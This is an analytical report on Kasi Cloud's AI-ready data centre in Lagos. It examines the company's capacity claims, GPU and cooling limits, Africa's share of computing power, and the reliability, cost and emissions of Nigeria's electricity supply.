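Adding planned or unfinished buildings easily brings the total to the high end. For instance, adding Nxtra's 29 MW to Johannisson's implied 24 MW gives 53 MW. Both estimates may therefore be reasonable, with the lower one closer to what customers could use in 2025 and the higher one closer to what operators had announced.

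The number of sites varies for similar reasons. allAfrica's *Airtel Nigeria Bets $120m On Ai With New Hyperscale Data Centre* gives 16 operational sites and The Issues Magazine about 17. Baxtel's *Kasi*, a directory page for Kasi Cloud's unbuilt second building, lists four separate Equinix sites in Lagos, along with Kasi's third building, which is also unbuilt. UrbanGeekz (2026) gives the highest count, 22, but four of those sites are mainly for disaster recovery and telecoms. Excluding them leaves 18 colocation sites, which is close to the other two counts.

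The Issues Magazine adds that most Nigerian facilities operate below 25 MW. This is true but makes them sound larger than they are, since the national total of 24 MW is spread over 17 sites, an average of 1.4 MW each. The first Kasi hall would add almost a quarter to that total, and the finished building would more than double it.

### First at what?

Kasi Cloud's claim to be "first" is wrong if it means the first site on offer to hyperscalers. Africa Data Centres and Rack Centre both offered sites earlier, and Rack Centre had described its own in nearly the same words. The claim would still be wrong if narrowed to carrier-neutral sites, because Rack Centre's LGS2 is carrier-neutral too.

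The claim also fails on operating capacity. LGS2 had more than twice the capacity of the 5.5 MW hall a year before that hall was due to enter service. If "first" means the first to host a hyperscaler, Kasi Cloud has given no evidence for the claim.

Kasi Cloud's strongest argument for being first is the size of customer it could eventually take. Three floors of Kasi LOS1 would be enough for a cloud company that wants 20 MW in one building, which LGS2 cannot provide. The nearest competitor is Airtel's Nxtra. If Baxtel's date is right, Airtel completed a building of similar size a few months before the Kasi ceremony. Kasi Cloud may have been first with a building on this scale, but the uncertainty over Nxtra makes it hard to be confident.

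The claim is stronger for the campus. None of the Lagos competitors compared here has planned a site close to 100 MW, so Kasi Cloud can fairly say it was the first of them to launch a building on a campus of that size, although 100 MW is a planned figure. The claim is less well supported for West Africa as a whole. One earlier site in Lagos is enough to disprove the broader claims, but the campus claim holds for the region only if nobody in Ghana, Senegal or Côte d'Ivoire launched a comparable campus first. Equinix operates in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, though it calls LG3 its first newly built data centre in West Africa and gives no capacity for its sites in those two countries. Kasi Cloud's release does not compare the campus with any site in the region.

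## How much AI computing an "AI-ready" building can hold

A building can be called "AI-ready" even if it has no GPUs. The number it could run depends on how many megawatts are available for computers and how much heat the cooling can remove from each rack. Kasi Cloud has published enough about both to allow rough estimates for Kasi LOS1.

### Why GPUs need dense racks and heavy cooling

GPUs that work on the same AI model exchange data constantly, and links of a metre or two are much faster than links across a hall. NVIDIA, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, therefore packs 72 of its newest GPUs, called Rubin, into one rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. That rack can draw up to 227 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's documentation for its power-management software. Many data centres in Lagos cater for racks of 5 to 10 kilowatts, Eleanya wrote in the account of the January tour,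 which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted.

In an air-cooled hall, fans pull cool air through each server and blow it out warm at the back. Air-handling units then pass the warm air over pipes of chilled water, and chillers remove the heat from the water. Kasi Cloud has this kind of chilled-water loop, with air-handling units more than 4 metres high.

Air carries little heat for its volume, which limits how much power an air-cooled rack can draw. The DGX B300, a fan-cooled NVIDIA server with eight GPUs of the previous generation, draws 14.5 kilowatts and moves about 0.7 cubic metres of air a second with its fans at 70%. At the same airflow per kilowatt, a 100-kilowatt rack would need almost 5 cubic metres of air a second. About 1.4 litres of water a second could carry away the same heat with the same rise in temperature.

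Liquid cooling takes advantage of this. Coolant flows through cold plates, metal blocks pressed against the chips, and carries the heat to an exchanger connected to the building's water loop. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's design for whole data centres, includes everything from the cold plates to the cooling towers outside.

The cooling parts inside a rack cost much less than the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* puts them at about $50,000 for a rack of 72 GPUs, rising to $56,000 in the next generation. Installing the pumps, pipes and heat exchangers in the building is harder.

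Liquid cooling has another advantage in a hot city. The DGX B300 needs air no warmer than 30°C, so an operator in Lagos has to chill the air for much of the year. NVIDIA specifies a water inlet temperature of 45°C for the Rubin rack, and water that warm could in principle release its heat to the outside air without a chiller.

### What Kasi Cloud designed and what it planned to start with

Agogbua told the January visitors that the building could handle 10 to 100 kilowatts per rack. He showed them a section reinforced for high-density halls and said, "You bring liquid directly to the rack, down to the chipset."

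In May, BusinessDay reported that GPU deployments would be limited in scale at first and would rely on air cooling. Agogbua had also described liquid cooling as still to come in his interview with Okonji. These statements are compatible if the building has the floor strength and pipe routes for liquid cooling, and the company plans to install the equipment when a customer asks for it. That would fit the company's plan to adapt floors as tenants arrive. In that case, the upper end of the 10-to-100-kilowatt range described the design, and probably not what a tenant could have used in the first months.

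Agogbua's count of 1,100 to 1,400 racks a floor is for racks at the low end of the power range. A floor's 8 MW divided among that many racks gives each one 5.7 to 7.3 kilowatts, about half of what a single DGX B300 needs. At 100 kilowatts a rack, the same floor can power only 80 racks.

Even Kasi Cloud's stated maximum of 100 kilowatts is too little for the newest rack systems. A Vera Rubin NVL72 at full power would draw more than twice that. Racks of the previous generation, Blackwell, already draw up to about 120 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*, and the racks NVIDIA plans for 2027 will need as much as 600.

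As long as Kasi LOS1 has only air cooling, it can't take NVIDIA's newest GPUs, the Rubin line, even in smaller units. According to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from another server maker, 2CRSi, every Rubin system needs liquid cooling. Power wouldn't rule out the smaller units, since the guide describes a server with eight Rubin GPUs that draws roughly 24 kilowatts, and four of these would just fit in a 100-kilowatt rack.

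### How many GPUs would fit

The table below gives upper limits, not counts of installed chips. It assumes that one kind of system uses all the power for computers and that the halls have the right cooling.

| System | GPUs per MW | First hall (5.5 MW) | Finished building (32 MW) | Planned campus (100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin racks, NVIDIA's figure | 400 | 2,200 | 12,800 | 40,000 |
| Rubin racks, Supermicro's figure | 230 | 1,270 | 7,400 | 23,000 |
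| Rubin servers, four to a 100 kW rack | 320 | 1,760 | 10,240 | 32,000 |
| Air-cooled DGX B300 servers | 550 | 3,030 | 17,700 | 55,200 |

NVIDIA's figure is the optimistic one for Rubin. It depends on MaxLPS, software that moves power between racks on the assumption that they rarely all peak together. According to NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, this lets an operator run up to 40% more GPUs on the same supply, but testing with Vera Rubin is still in progress, according to NVIDIA's documentation. The documentation also assumes a PUE of 1.1. If NVIDIA's megawatts include that overhead, the ceilings for Kasi Cloud would be about 10% higher, because Kasi Cloud's megawatts exclude cooling.

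Supermicro allows 5 MW for 1,152 GPUs. The GPUs fill 16 racks, which need 3.6 MW at full power. The other 1.4 MW is presumably for networks, storage and perhaps cooling. The 5 MW figure is probably closer to what a cautious operator would plan for.

The air-cooled row has the highest GPU counts but not the most computing power. One Rubin GPU does about 2.8 times as much work as one GPU in a DGX B300, according to NVIDIA's peak figures for running models at low precision, so 1,270 Rubin GPUs would slightly outperform 3,030 of the older ones. The air-cooled figures also allow no power for network switches or storage, and they are hard to reconcile with the "limited" deployment that Kasi Cloud described.

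The largest AI sites are far bigger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces reference design for gargantuan gigawatt scale Omniverse DSX data centers* gives 1.2 gigawatts for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and 2 gigawatts for one in Georgia. Kasi Cloud's whole campus would have about a twelfth of the Abilene site's power, and its first hall less than half a percent. A site NVIDIA is working on in Japan, with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, may be a fairer comparison for a national project. A full Kasi campus could hold roughly that many GPUs.

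Kasi Cloud's tenants would have to buy the GPUs, so the number in the building depends mostly on whether the company finds tenants who can afford them. Cassava Technologies, the parent group of Africa Data Centres, expects to spend about $720 million on up to 12,000 GPUs, or about $60,000 each including supporting infrastructure. At that price, enough Rubin GPUs to fill the first hall would cost between $76 million and $132 million. Enough for the whole campus would cost between $1.4 billion and $2.4 billion, several times the campus's $250 million budget.

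### Running, adapting and training models

Running a trained AI model takes relatively little hardware. A DGX B300, an air-cooled server, has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) needs about 1 terabyte if each parameter takes one byte, so one server could run a very large open model. A few racks of these servers could run a bank's chatbot or a speech service for many thousands of users.

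A small deployment can also easily handle fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, such as recordings in Yoruba or Hausa. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI infrastructure in Africa, recommends this approach and cites Sunbird AI, a Ugandan team that adapted open models to local languages. Similarly, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, who heads Nigeria's information technology agency, NITDA, thought Africa would do better to develop talent and small language models than to try to catch up on massive infrastructure (TechCabal, *NITDA’s Kashifu Inuwa sees small language models as Africa’s entry into AI*, 2025).

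A data centre's size starts to matter when training a large model from scratch. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA chip. Manouan and colleagues estimate that renting them for three months would cost over $60 million. At 16-bit precision, a common format for training, one Rubin GPU is about as fast as four H100s. A first hall full of Rubin GPUs would therefore match about 5,000 to 9,000 H100s, and could repeat Meta's run in roughly five to ten months if a single customer rented all of it. The full campus could in theory do it in about two weeks.

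A 100 MW site in Lagos could therefore train a large model. Techpoint Africa's *AI infrastructure in Nigeria* predicts that large-scale training in the country will remain constrained until sites of that size are fully running, which fits this arithmetic. The case for training a frontier model there, one that competes with the best in the world, is much weaker, because the final run is only part of the computing a developer needs. The $5.6 million figure that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave for one of its training runs left out all the earlier research and failed experiments, as Manouan and colleagues point out. A developer in Lagos would have to do all of that work on one campus, while competing with developers whose sites are ten or twenty times the size.

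### How many GPUs Africa has

Nobody seems to have a full count. Manouan and colleagues built an online map from public sources, the Africa Compute Tracker, and put the number of supercomputing systems at up to 35, in 11 countries. They describe the GPUs in five of them:

- Senegal: 48
- South Africa: 36
- Morocco: about 32, after two upgrades
- Côte d'Ivoire: 24
- Tunisia: 8

That makes about 148 GPUs, roughly as many as two Vera Rubin racks hold. Of these, 108 use designs from 2017 or earlier, and some standard techniques for speeding up language models don't run on the older chips.

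The study also exaggerates the gap in speed between these machines and NVIDIA's latest servers. Supercomputer rankings use calculations at high precision, as in weather forecasting, while the headline figures for AI servers use very low precision. A Rubin GPU is about 1,500 times faster at very low precision than at high precision. At high precision, Morocco's Toubkal supercomputer matches about 95 Rubin GPUs, though the study equates it with a single older AI server. But the low-precision figures are the relevant ones for AI work, and Africa's public machines are far behind on those.

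Commercial GPUs are harder to count. Airtel Nigeria received its first shipment for the Nxtra site in August 2025, but allAfrica didn't report the number or model. Udutech, a Nigerian company, launched a rental service in Lagos the same month, and its non-profit sister organisation, Alliance4AI, has gathered about $8 million worth of GPUs for students and innovation hubs across Africa, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria’s next big export isn’t oil, it’s AI computing power*. At Cassava's figure of $60,000 each, that would be about 130 GPUs, or more if they were cheaper models.

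Cassava plans to install 12,000 GPUs across several countries, by far the largest number cited. The schedule was for a first cluster in South Africa by June 2025, then installations in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria (Nanyang Technological University, 2025). The Rockefeller Foundation has arranged for some of its grantees in Nigeria and seven other countries to use Cassava's computing. Because they can do so over the internet, this doesn't show that Cassava has GPUs in Nigeria. In Uganda, a separate 10 MW supercomputer is planned next to a hydropower station, with a first phase due in the second half of 2026.

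Airtel and Udutech have hardware in Lagos, but neither report gives the amount, so Nigeria's total is unknown. If Kasi Cloud filled just its first hall with GPUs, it would probably have more AI computing than all the public supercomputers in the study combined.

### Where "less than 1% of global compute" comes from

Speakers at African technology events often say that the continent has less than 1% of the world's computing power. The dated versions of the claim differ in what they measure:

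| Date | Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1% of "digital infrastructure" | Unnamed analysts, in allAfrica |
| November 2025 | Less than 1% of data centre capacity | GSMA, the mobile operators' association |
| January 2026 | Less than 1% of announced GPU capacity | Eleanya, without a source |
| April 2026 | 0.6% of data centre and computing capacity | Abdullahi of NITDA |

GSMA's *MWC25 Kigali* (2025) is the clearest of these, and it is about data centres. Abdullahi's figure, from a panel discussion covered in TechCabal's *Africa can’t build 54 clouds, and importing one won’t fix it* (2026), combines data centres and computing, although the two can differ a lot. For example, a hall full of bank servers adds to a country's data centre capacity but contributes almost nothing to AI training.

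A rough check supports the claim for data centres. Techpoint Africa puts the continent's operating capacity at 360 MW. Data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or an average of 47,000 MW. That would put Africa's share at just under 0.8%. The true share is probably lower, because this calculation compares Africa's full capacity with average global use.

There is no comparable check for GPUs. Africa's share of the world's AI computing is probably well below 1%, given how few GPUs are known to be there and how large the American sites are. This is a guess, and the 1% figure is better evidence about buildings than about the chips in them.

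### Would GPUs in Lagos give researchers more access?

The case for local GPUs starts from another widely repeated figure, which originated in the United Nations Development Programme's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power it needs*. The analysis covered up to 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for AI competitions. The other 95% relied on Colab, a Google service that provides older GPUs free for a few hours a week. Many Zindi members are students, and people who enter competitions may not need much computing power, so the 5% doesn't necessarily hold for companies or university laboratories. Still, the analysis shows that many data scientists had very little computing power.

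Payment is one obstacle. Foreign cloud companies usually want a credit card and charge in dollars, but only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. When the naira falls, a Nigerian team's bill in naira rises even if its usage stays the same. A provider in Lagos can accept naira and bank transfers, but it still has to buy its GPUs in dollars, so a fall in the naira will eventually raise its prices.

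The best-documented Nigerian example is AI BRIDGE, a project to reduce gender bias in data for African-language AI. Its team waited weeks for GPUs on foreign clouds and had doubts about keeping data abroad, according to AfricaNewsAnalysis' *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI* (2026). The team turned to Udutech's founder, Alex Tsado, whose service rented it GPUs in Nigeria for about 30% less than the alternatives. The computing time for one training task fell from 30 days to 18 hours.

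The shorter queue and lower price benefit the team. The 40-fold speed-up is weaker evidence for local hosting, because a GPU's speed doesn't depend on its location. The team must have had more or better GPUs than in the 30-day case, and the same GPUs in Frankfurt would have finished just as quickly. Distance matters for a voice assistant, where a person is waiting for an answer, but it hardly affects an overnight training job.

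Prices are harder to compare. Udutech advertises GPUs for under $1 an hour, while Manouan and colleagues give about $2.20 for a reserved H100 in September 2025. But TechCabal doesn't name the chip Udutech offers at that price in its report on the company, and older models rent for much less than an H100 anywhere.

A local operator's cost per rented hour depends heavily on how much of the time its GPUs are rented. TechCabal reports that operators spend 20 to 30% of the hardware's cost each year on electricity, cooling and staff. If a GPU and its share of the server cost $30,000 and last five years, and running them costs 25% of that price each year, the operator has to earn $13,500 a year from the GPU to break even. That works out to about $1.54 an hour if the GPU is always rented, or around $6 if it is rented a quarter of the time. To match the $2.20 price, the operator would have to keep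 it rented about 70% of the time.

It is doubtful that Nigeria has enough demand to fill a hall with Rubin GPUs. The World Economic Forum estimates that African researchers, startups and smaller firms have an unmet need for 7 million GPU-hours of model training over three years. Spread evenly, that would occupy only about 270 GPUs, while the first hall at Kasi LOS1 could hold at least 1,270. The estimate excludes running finished models, which could become the larger use, and cheaper access would create more demand. Still, a full hall would need banks, telecoms companies or foreign cloud providers as its main customers, with researchers taking a small share.

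Researchers can also get computing without any new building in Africa. In February 2026, the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca and its partners promised 1.5 million GPU-hours to 130 African innovators, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). That is more than a fifth of the 7 million hours and averages about 11,500 hours per innovator. But such grants end, and the donor decides who gets them. A commercial service in Lagos would be open to anyone who can pay, which would help funded startups more than students.

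### Nigeria's proposal to pool computing

In October 2026, Nigeria proposed that African countries share their GPUs. At Build 2026, a conference in Abuja led by the federal communications ministry, the head of the National Centre for AI and Robotics, representing the minister, suggested linking Nigeria's GPUs with those of Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya, according to Camara's *Infrastructures IA* on the Senegalese site PressAfrik. Together, the four countries would develop large language models that none of them could run alone.

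"Linking" could mean two different things. The easier one is a shared booking system, in which a researcher in Dakar sends a job to a cluster in Lagos and the whole job runs there. One country's idle GPUs could then run another's jobs.

Training one model on GPUs in all four countries at once is harder. Inside a Vera Rubin rack, each GPU can exchange up to 3 terabytes a second with its neighbours, more than a hundred times what a 100-gigabit line between two countries can carry. Lagos and Nairobi are about 3,800 kilometres apart, so a signal needs at least 38 milliseconds for the round trip. It may take longer in practice, because nearly half of the internet traffic between African countries passes through exchange points outside the continent, according to Manouan and colleagues. Training methods that exchange updates less often can work over such distances, but they are harder to run well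 and suit clusters of similar speed. Senegal's 48 GPUs use a 2017 design and would slow down newer ones.

Manouan and colleagues recommend EuroHPC, Europe's shared computing programme, as a model. It has 36 member countries and a budget of around €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its largest machine, JUPITER, has 24,000 NVIDIA chips on one site, and researchers from many countries can use it. Manouan and colleagues estimate that an African equivalent would cost about $10 billion, or 17% of a planned continental AI fund. Under that approach, the four governments would agree on one or two sites with good power and network connections, buy GPUs together, and divide the computing time. A building like Kasi LOS1 could be a candidate if it had liquid cooling by then and the other three countries were willing to fund a cluster in Lagos.

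## Where the electricity comes from

An AI training run can last for weeks and bank payments arrive at all hours, so a data centre needs uninterrupted power. Nigeria's grid isn't reliable enough to provide this. Kasi Cloud plans to connect directly to the high-voltage network and add its own supply from gas, solar panels and batteries, but much of this system was still at the planning stage when the company held its ceremony.

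### What the grid delivered in 2026

Nigeria's grid-connected power stations have an installed capacity of 13,625 MW. In April 2026 an average of only 4,286 MW was available, and the grid used 4,048 MW of it, according to the national electricity regulator's *Operational Performance Factsheet April 2026* (NERC, 2026). Shared among more than 200 million people, the power used is about 20 watts each, enough for two LED bulbs, and it has to supply factories and offices as well as homes.

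Average available capacity in the first quarter was 942 MW, or 17%, lower than in the previous quarter, Arise News' *NERC Report* shows. Gas shortages were one reason. Anthony-Uko's *National Grid Power Supply Drops to 32% in February* linked that month's decline to worsening gas shortfalls. Of the 28 plants on the grid, 23 are thermal and five are hydroelectric, according to The Whistler's *Over 60% of installed power capacity idle*.

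Monthly averages don't show sudden failures. allAfrica reported that on 19 October supply fell from 3,647 MW at noon to 675 MW an hour later, and that the plants that went offline included Egbin, the large gas-fired station in Lagos State. On 20 November supply fell from 3,990 MW at midnight to 781 MW later in the day, according to *Power supply crashes to 781MW as four lines trip* (Esiedesa, 2026).

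The grid's operator, NISO, denies that either event was a national collapse. It said the October trips affected only a section of the grid and called the November event a transmission line disturbance (Akpan, 2026, *Four transmission lines trip in 16 minutes, disrupt power supply nationwide*). In June it had the same argument with the generating companies over a failure around Lagos (Ojo, 2026, *NISO*). WeeTracker's *Nigeria’s Billion-Dollar Data Centre Boom Confronts Chronic Power Crisis* cites a count of three collapses in 2025 up to September, after eight major disturbances in 2024. Whether 2026 was any better depends partly on whose definition of a collapse one uses.

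The November event cut supply in Lagos, so what it is called makes little difference to a tenant in Lekki. In August, when the grid fell to 1,132 MW, Eko Disco, which distributes electricity in the south of the city, told customers it was rationing power, according to allAfrica.

The grid can also supply power of poor quality. allAfrica reported that voltage and frequency were both outside the approved limits in April. Computers need a steady voltage, and if the supply strays too far, a data centre's protective equipment disconnects from the grid and switches to batteries, even though there is no power cut.

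Most Nigerian businesses combine grid supply with diesel generators, according to AI Magazine's profile of Kasi Cloud. Operators cited by BusinessDay say diesel backup can account for up to 40% of a data centre's operating costs.

### From the transmission line to the rack

Nigeria moves electricity over long distances at 330 and 132 kilovolts (kV). Distribution companies then lower the voltage and carry the power to most customers on local lines. Kasi Cloud's launch release lists a direct 132 kV connection to the Transmission Company of Nigeria (TCN), which would bypass the distributor. This would remove one common source of faults and rationing, but it would not protect the data centre from a gas shortage or a failure on the 330 kV network, where the October trips happened.

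A substation on the campus lowers the voltage, and four lines carry the power to the building. In the January tour account that MEXC reposted, Eleanya described these as four independent high-voltage feeds, and Agogbua said that any two would be enough. But Agogbua had also told Okonji that "everything is radially configured", which means that lines run outwards from one source. The four lines probably all start at the campus substation. If so, they protect the building against a damaged cable but not against the loss of the 132 kV supply.

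By comparison, a planned project at a Lagos brewery would have its own batteries and lines from two transmission substations, Akangba and Ijora, each about 3 kilometres away, according to MIGA, the World Bank Group's investment insurer. Two lines from different substations can offer more protection than four from the same one, although a failure of the whole grid would still disable both.

When the grid fails, a bank of batteries called the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over at once and typically runs the computers for some minutes while generators start. Kasi Cloud chose lithium-ion batteries, which last 8 to 15 years instead of 3 to 5. It designed reinforced bunkers for them beneath the building because these batteries can burn without outside oxygen.

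The release gives the redundancy as N+1, where N is the number of units needed to carry the full load and 1 is a spare. If the first hall and its cooling needed four generators of 2.5 MW each, N+1 would mean five. The hall could then keep running if any one generator broke down, but a spare wouldn't help if the gas supply to all five stopped. Kasi Cloud faces this risk because its gas plant would depend on the same fuel that the grid's power stations are short of. The company has not announced a gas supplier or the plant's size.

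Solar panels on the site could supply only a little of its electricity. Even if they covered all four hectares, their peak output would be about 8 MW. If they averaged 15% of that, a reasonable figure for cloudy Lagos, they would produce about 10.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or million kilowatt-hours) a year. That is about 14% of what the first hall would use when full and less than 1% of the campus's use. Any more solar power would have to come over the grid from panels elsewhere.

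The batteries in the "hybrid" plan are also different from the UPS. Kasi Cloud would need more than 100 megawatt-hours of storage to run the full first hall through a 12-hour night, while ten minutes of UPS cover for the computers takes less than 1 megawatt-hour.

| Part of the system | What Kasi Cloud has described | Evidence by the May 2026 ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to TCN | Direct, at 132 kV | In the list of specifications, without a switch-on date |
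| Campus substation | Private, with a 60 MW transformer | Agogbua spoke of it as already in place in December 2025 |
| Lines, busbars and transformers in the building | Four feeds, separate A and B paths | Partly installed in January |
| UPS | Lithium-ion batteries | Described in January, no published test |
| Gas generation | Part of a hybrid supply | Planned, size and supplier not announced |
| Solar and battery storage | Part of a hybrid supply | Planned, size not announced |

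The best evidence for the equipment inside the building comes from the tour, where Eleanya saw large transformers in their rooms and workers installing steel supports for the busbars, the solid metal conductors that carry power to the racks. This doesn't show that the whole system works, and the company scheduled systems integration for after the ceremony. Kasi Cloud worked directly with Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, on what AI Magazine called a wholesale redesign for African conditions, but a redesigned system needs testing at least as much as a standard one.

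### How much power the campus would draw

Kasi Cloud's target for PUE, the ratio of total power draw to IT load, is 1.6 or lower. At 1.6, the first hall's 5.5 MW IT load would bring its total draw to 8.8 MW. Running at full load, the hall would use about 77 GWh a year.

In December 2025, Agogbua had given Okonji a stricter target, 1.45 or lower. The table shows what the change is worth.

| | IT load | Total at PUE 1.45 | Total at PUE 1.6 | Yearly use at 1.6, if full |
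|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hall | 5.5 MW | 8.0 MW | 8.8 MW | 77 GWh |
| Finished building | 32 MW | 46 MW | 51 MW | 449 GWh |
| Planned campus | 100 MW | 145 MW | 160 MW | 1,402 GWh |

Kasi Cloud did not explain the looser target, which may be more realistic for a building that starts with air cooling in a hot city. Liquid cooling should lower the ratio, as Agogbua told Okonji. He also expected solar power to improve it, but that is a misunderstanding or a slip, because PUE depends on how much energy a site uses, not on where it comes from.

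The PUE will probably be worse than either target when the first tenants move in, because some pumps and fans run and some electrical losses occur however few computers are on. If tenants draw 1 MW and the overhead is also 1 MW, the PUE is 2.

TechEconomy's *Power ‘No Longer a Problem’ for African Data Centers* (2025) reports that the substation has a 60 MW transformer. That is enough for the finished building's 51 MW, but not for a second building or for N+1 redundancy, which would need another transformer of the same size. If the 7.5 MW ecosystem floor is in addition to the four data floors, the building would draw about 63 MW, slightly more than the transformer could supply.

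Sources differ on what the larger figure for the substation, 100 MW, measures. Agogbua told Okonji that the substation could deliver 100 MW to the campus, and Osasome's *Kasi Cloud set to launch Nigeria’s first AI-ready hyperscale data centre* also describes a 100 MW substation. The Issues Magazine reported that it could scale to about 100 MW of IT load. If the substation can deliver 100 MW in total, it can support 62.5 MW of computers at the target PUE, or about two of the three planned buildings. Supporting 100 MW of computers at that PUE would take 160 MW, far more than the 60 MW transformer alone can provide, so the company would have to add transformers and TCN would have to agree to supply the power.

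### Is power scarce?

Agogbua told a data centre conference in Lagos in October 2025 that power "isn't scarce" and that "the challenge is reliable delivery and quality". Roger Shutte of MTN Nigeria agreed that power was "just a challenge". Both had an interest in sounding confident, as did the conference's sponsors, including Equinix and two other infrastructure operators. Krishnan Ranganath of Africa Data Centres, a competitor, was less optimistic and said that power "always remains an issue in Nigeria", especially transmission, according to TechEconomy. Bill Kleyman, the keynote speaker at another industry event, warned that unreliable supply could severely limit the growth of data centres across Africa (Nairametrics' *Africa's data center power demand grows 25% annually* (2025)).

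A year later, the national chairman of Nigeria's governing party asked where the power would come from if the country expands its data centres from about 50 MW of IT load to 200 MW over five years, as it wants to do, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Targets 200MW of Data Centre Capacity*.

At a PUE of 1.6, 200 MW of computers would draw 320 MW. The existing 50 MW would account for 80 MW of this at the same ratio, so reaching the target would add 240 MW of demand.

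Agogbua is right about power stations. In April, about 9,300 MW of installed capacity was unavailable, nearly 40 times the new demand of 240 MW. Returning even a small part of it to service would easily cover that demand.

The chairman's question is a good one if it concerns electricity that is usable today. The grid used 94% of its available capacity in April, leaving an average of 238 MW unused. The new data centres would take all of that, and they would need it at every hour, even when the margin is smaller or negative.

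Agogbua's diagnosis also leaves out the part of the electricity shortage caused by a lack of gas at gas-fired plants. Better lines and substations would fix delivery, but they wouldn't help those plants generate electricity.

Power would not be plentiful at the scale now projected for Nigeria's data centres unless the grid changed greatly. A Lagos State official told guests at the Kasi launch that the state alone expects more than 250 MW of data centres by 2030 (TechCabal's *Lagos wants to triple its data centre capacity by 2030*). BusinessDay reported that Agogbua cited an estimate from NITDA, the information technology agency, that Nigeria may ultimately need 1.9 GW. With overhead, that would be about 3 GW, or three quarters of what the grid delivered in April.

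The widely reported figure of 1.3 gigawatts should be left out of the argument, because no site in Nigeria comes near it. Arise News' *Nigeria Has Data Centre That Consumes As Much Power As Lagos* attributes to Abdullahi, NITDA's head, a statement about data centres that consume that much, but he may have been talking about data centres abroad.

The government has started some repairs to the grid and President Bola Tinubu has promised further improvements, but neither adds power for a data centre that opens in 2026. In September 2026, the government began building a control centre in Osogbo to replace a 64-year-old one (Mojeed, 2026, *FG breaks ground on new National Control Centre to strengthen grid reliability*). It should eventually help operators detect and contain faults faster. In November, Tinubu's election manifesto promised stronger generation, transmission and distribution, and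 reliable electricity for factories (Ogundapo, 2026, *2027*).

### Would data centres take power from households?

Some Nigerian households go without grid electricity for more than 20 hours a day, according to BusinessDay, so a data centre that runs day and night is easy to criticise. Agogbua said one Kasi building could use more power than some small Nigerian cities receive.

In April, Nigeria's grid delivered electricity at a rate of about 177 kilowatt-hours per person a year, for all purposes. At that rate, a full campus would use as much as about 8 million people, and a full first hall as much as about 435,000.

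Whether those people would lose anything depends on where the campus gets its power. When the grid is short, each megawatt that goes to Lekki leaves distributors elsewhere with one less to supply. Generating companies may well prefer to sell to the campus, because distributors lost ₦140.6 billion in the first quarter to technical faults, poor billing and unpaid bills. A data centre with its own gas plant takes nothing from the grid, though it may compete with power stations for gas.

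However, data centres can also add to the electricity supply. Tola Talabi, who runs the power company Elektron Energy, told the 2025 conference that their stable, long-term demand persuades lenders to finance new plants. Elektron is developing a $50 million plant on Victoria Island, meant to serve several data centres and take much of the district off the national grid. If it works, other customers will benefit too. Talabi has a commercial interest because he sells power to data centres, but his reasoning is sound, since a bank would rather lend against one ten-year contract than against thousands of small customers who may not pay.

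The argument is weaker when the plant already exists. TechEconomy reported that the communications minister has visited Egbin as a possible site for a national data park. Egbin supplies over 16% of the grid's electricity, so a data park there would take power from other customers unless the station's planned expansion comes first. The park would also need backup power, as the October failure showed.

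South Africans have the same worry. Bizcommunity's *AI data centres could make electricity more expensive* argues that new data centres will worsen the country's energy problems and need regulation.

### Cost and emissions

Kasi Cloud has not published what it expects to pay for electricity. Customers on Nigeria's best-supplied distribution lines, which are promised 20 hours of power a day, paid about ₦209.5 per kilowatt-hour from July 2024, or 14 US cents at the time. A customer connected to the transmission network would negotiate different terms. The rules may change, because the Electricity Act 2023 lets states run their own electricity markets (PwC's *Annual Power and Utilities Roundtable 2025*).

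The table gives rough estimates for the first hall when full, at a PUE of 1.6. The estimates are based on gas at $10 per million British thermal units in an engine that turns 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, and diesel at $1 a litre in a generator that burns 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. These inputs are round numbers rather than quoted prices, and the grid figures are also approximate.

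| Supply | Cost per kWh | CO₂ per kWh | CO₂ a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines on site | 8.5 cents, fuel only | 0.5 kg | 39,000 tonnes |
| Diesel generators on site | 27 cents, fuel only | 0.73 kg | 56,000 tonnes |
| Nigerian grid | About 14 cents (2024) | About 0.4 kg | 31,000 tonnes |
| South African grid | 10 to 15 cents | About 0.9 kg | 69,000 tonnes |
| Kenyan grid | About 15 cents | About 0.1 kg | 8,000 tonnes |

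On these assumptions, a tenant in Lagos would pay about three times as much for fuel when the building runs on diesel as when it runs on gas. For the first hall, the difference would be about $14 million a year.

Nigerian operators spend about $1 million per megawatt on their own generation, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *‘Nigeria needs 72 data centres to power $1 trillion economy’*. At that price, buying gas engines adds only about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour over ten years of constant running, or 11 cents if they run a tenth of the time as backup, before interest and maintenance. Installing 160 MW for the full campus would cost $160 million, excluding the spare unit, which is a large sum compared with the project's $250 million budget.

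Gas could make Lagos competitive on price with Johannesburg or Nairobi if the supply is reliable. Gas power in Lagos would also produce lower emissions than South Africa's electricity, most of which comes from coal. South African operators use diesel too, and keep "vast fleets" of generators to guarantee uptime, according to the University of Cape Town's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories*.

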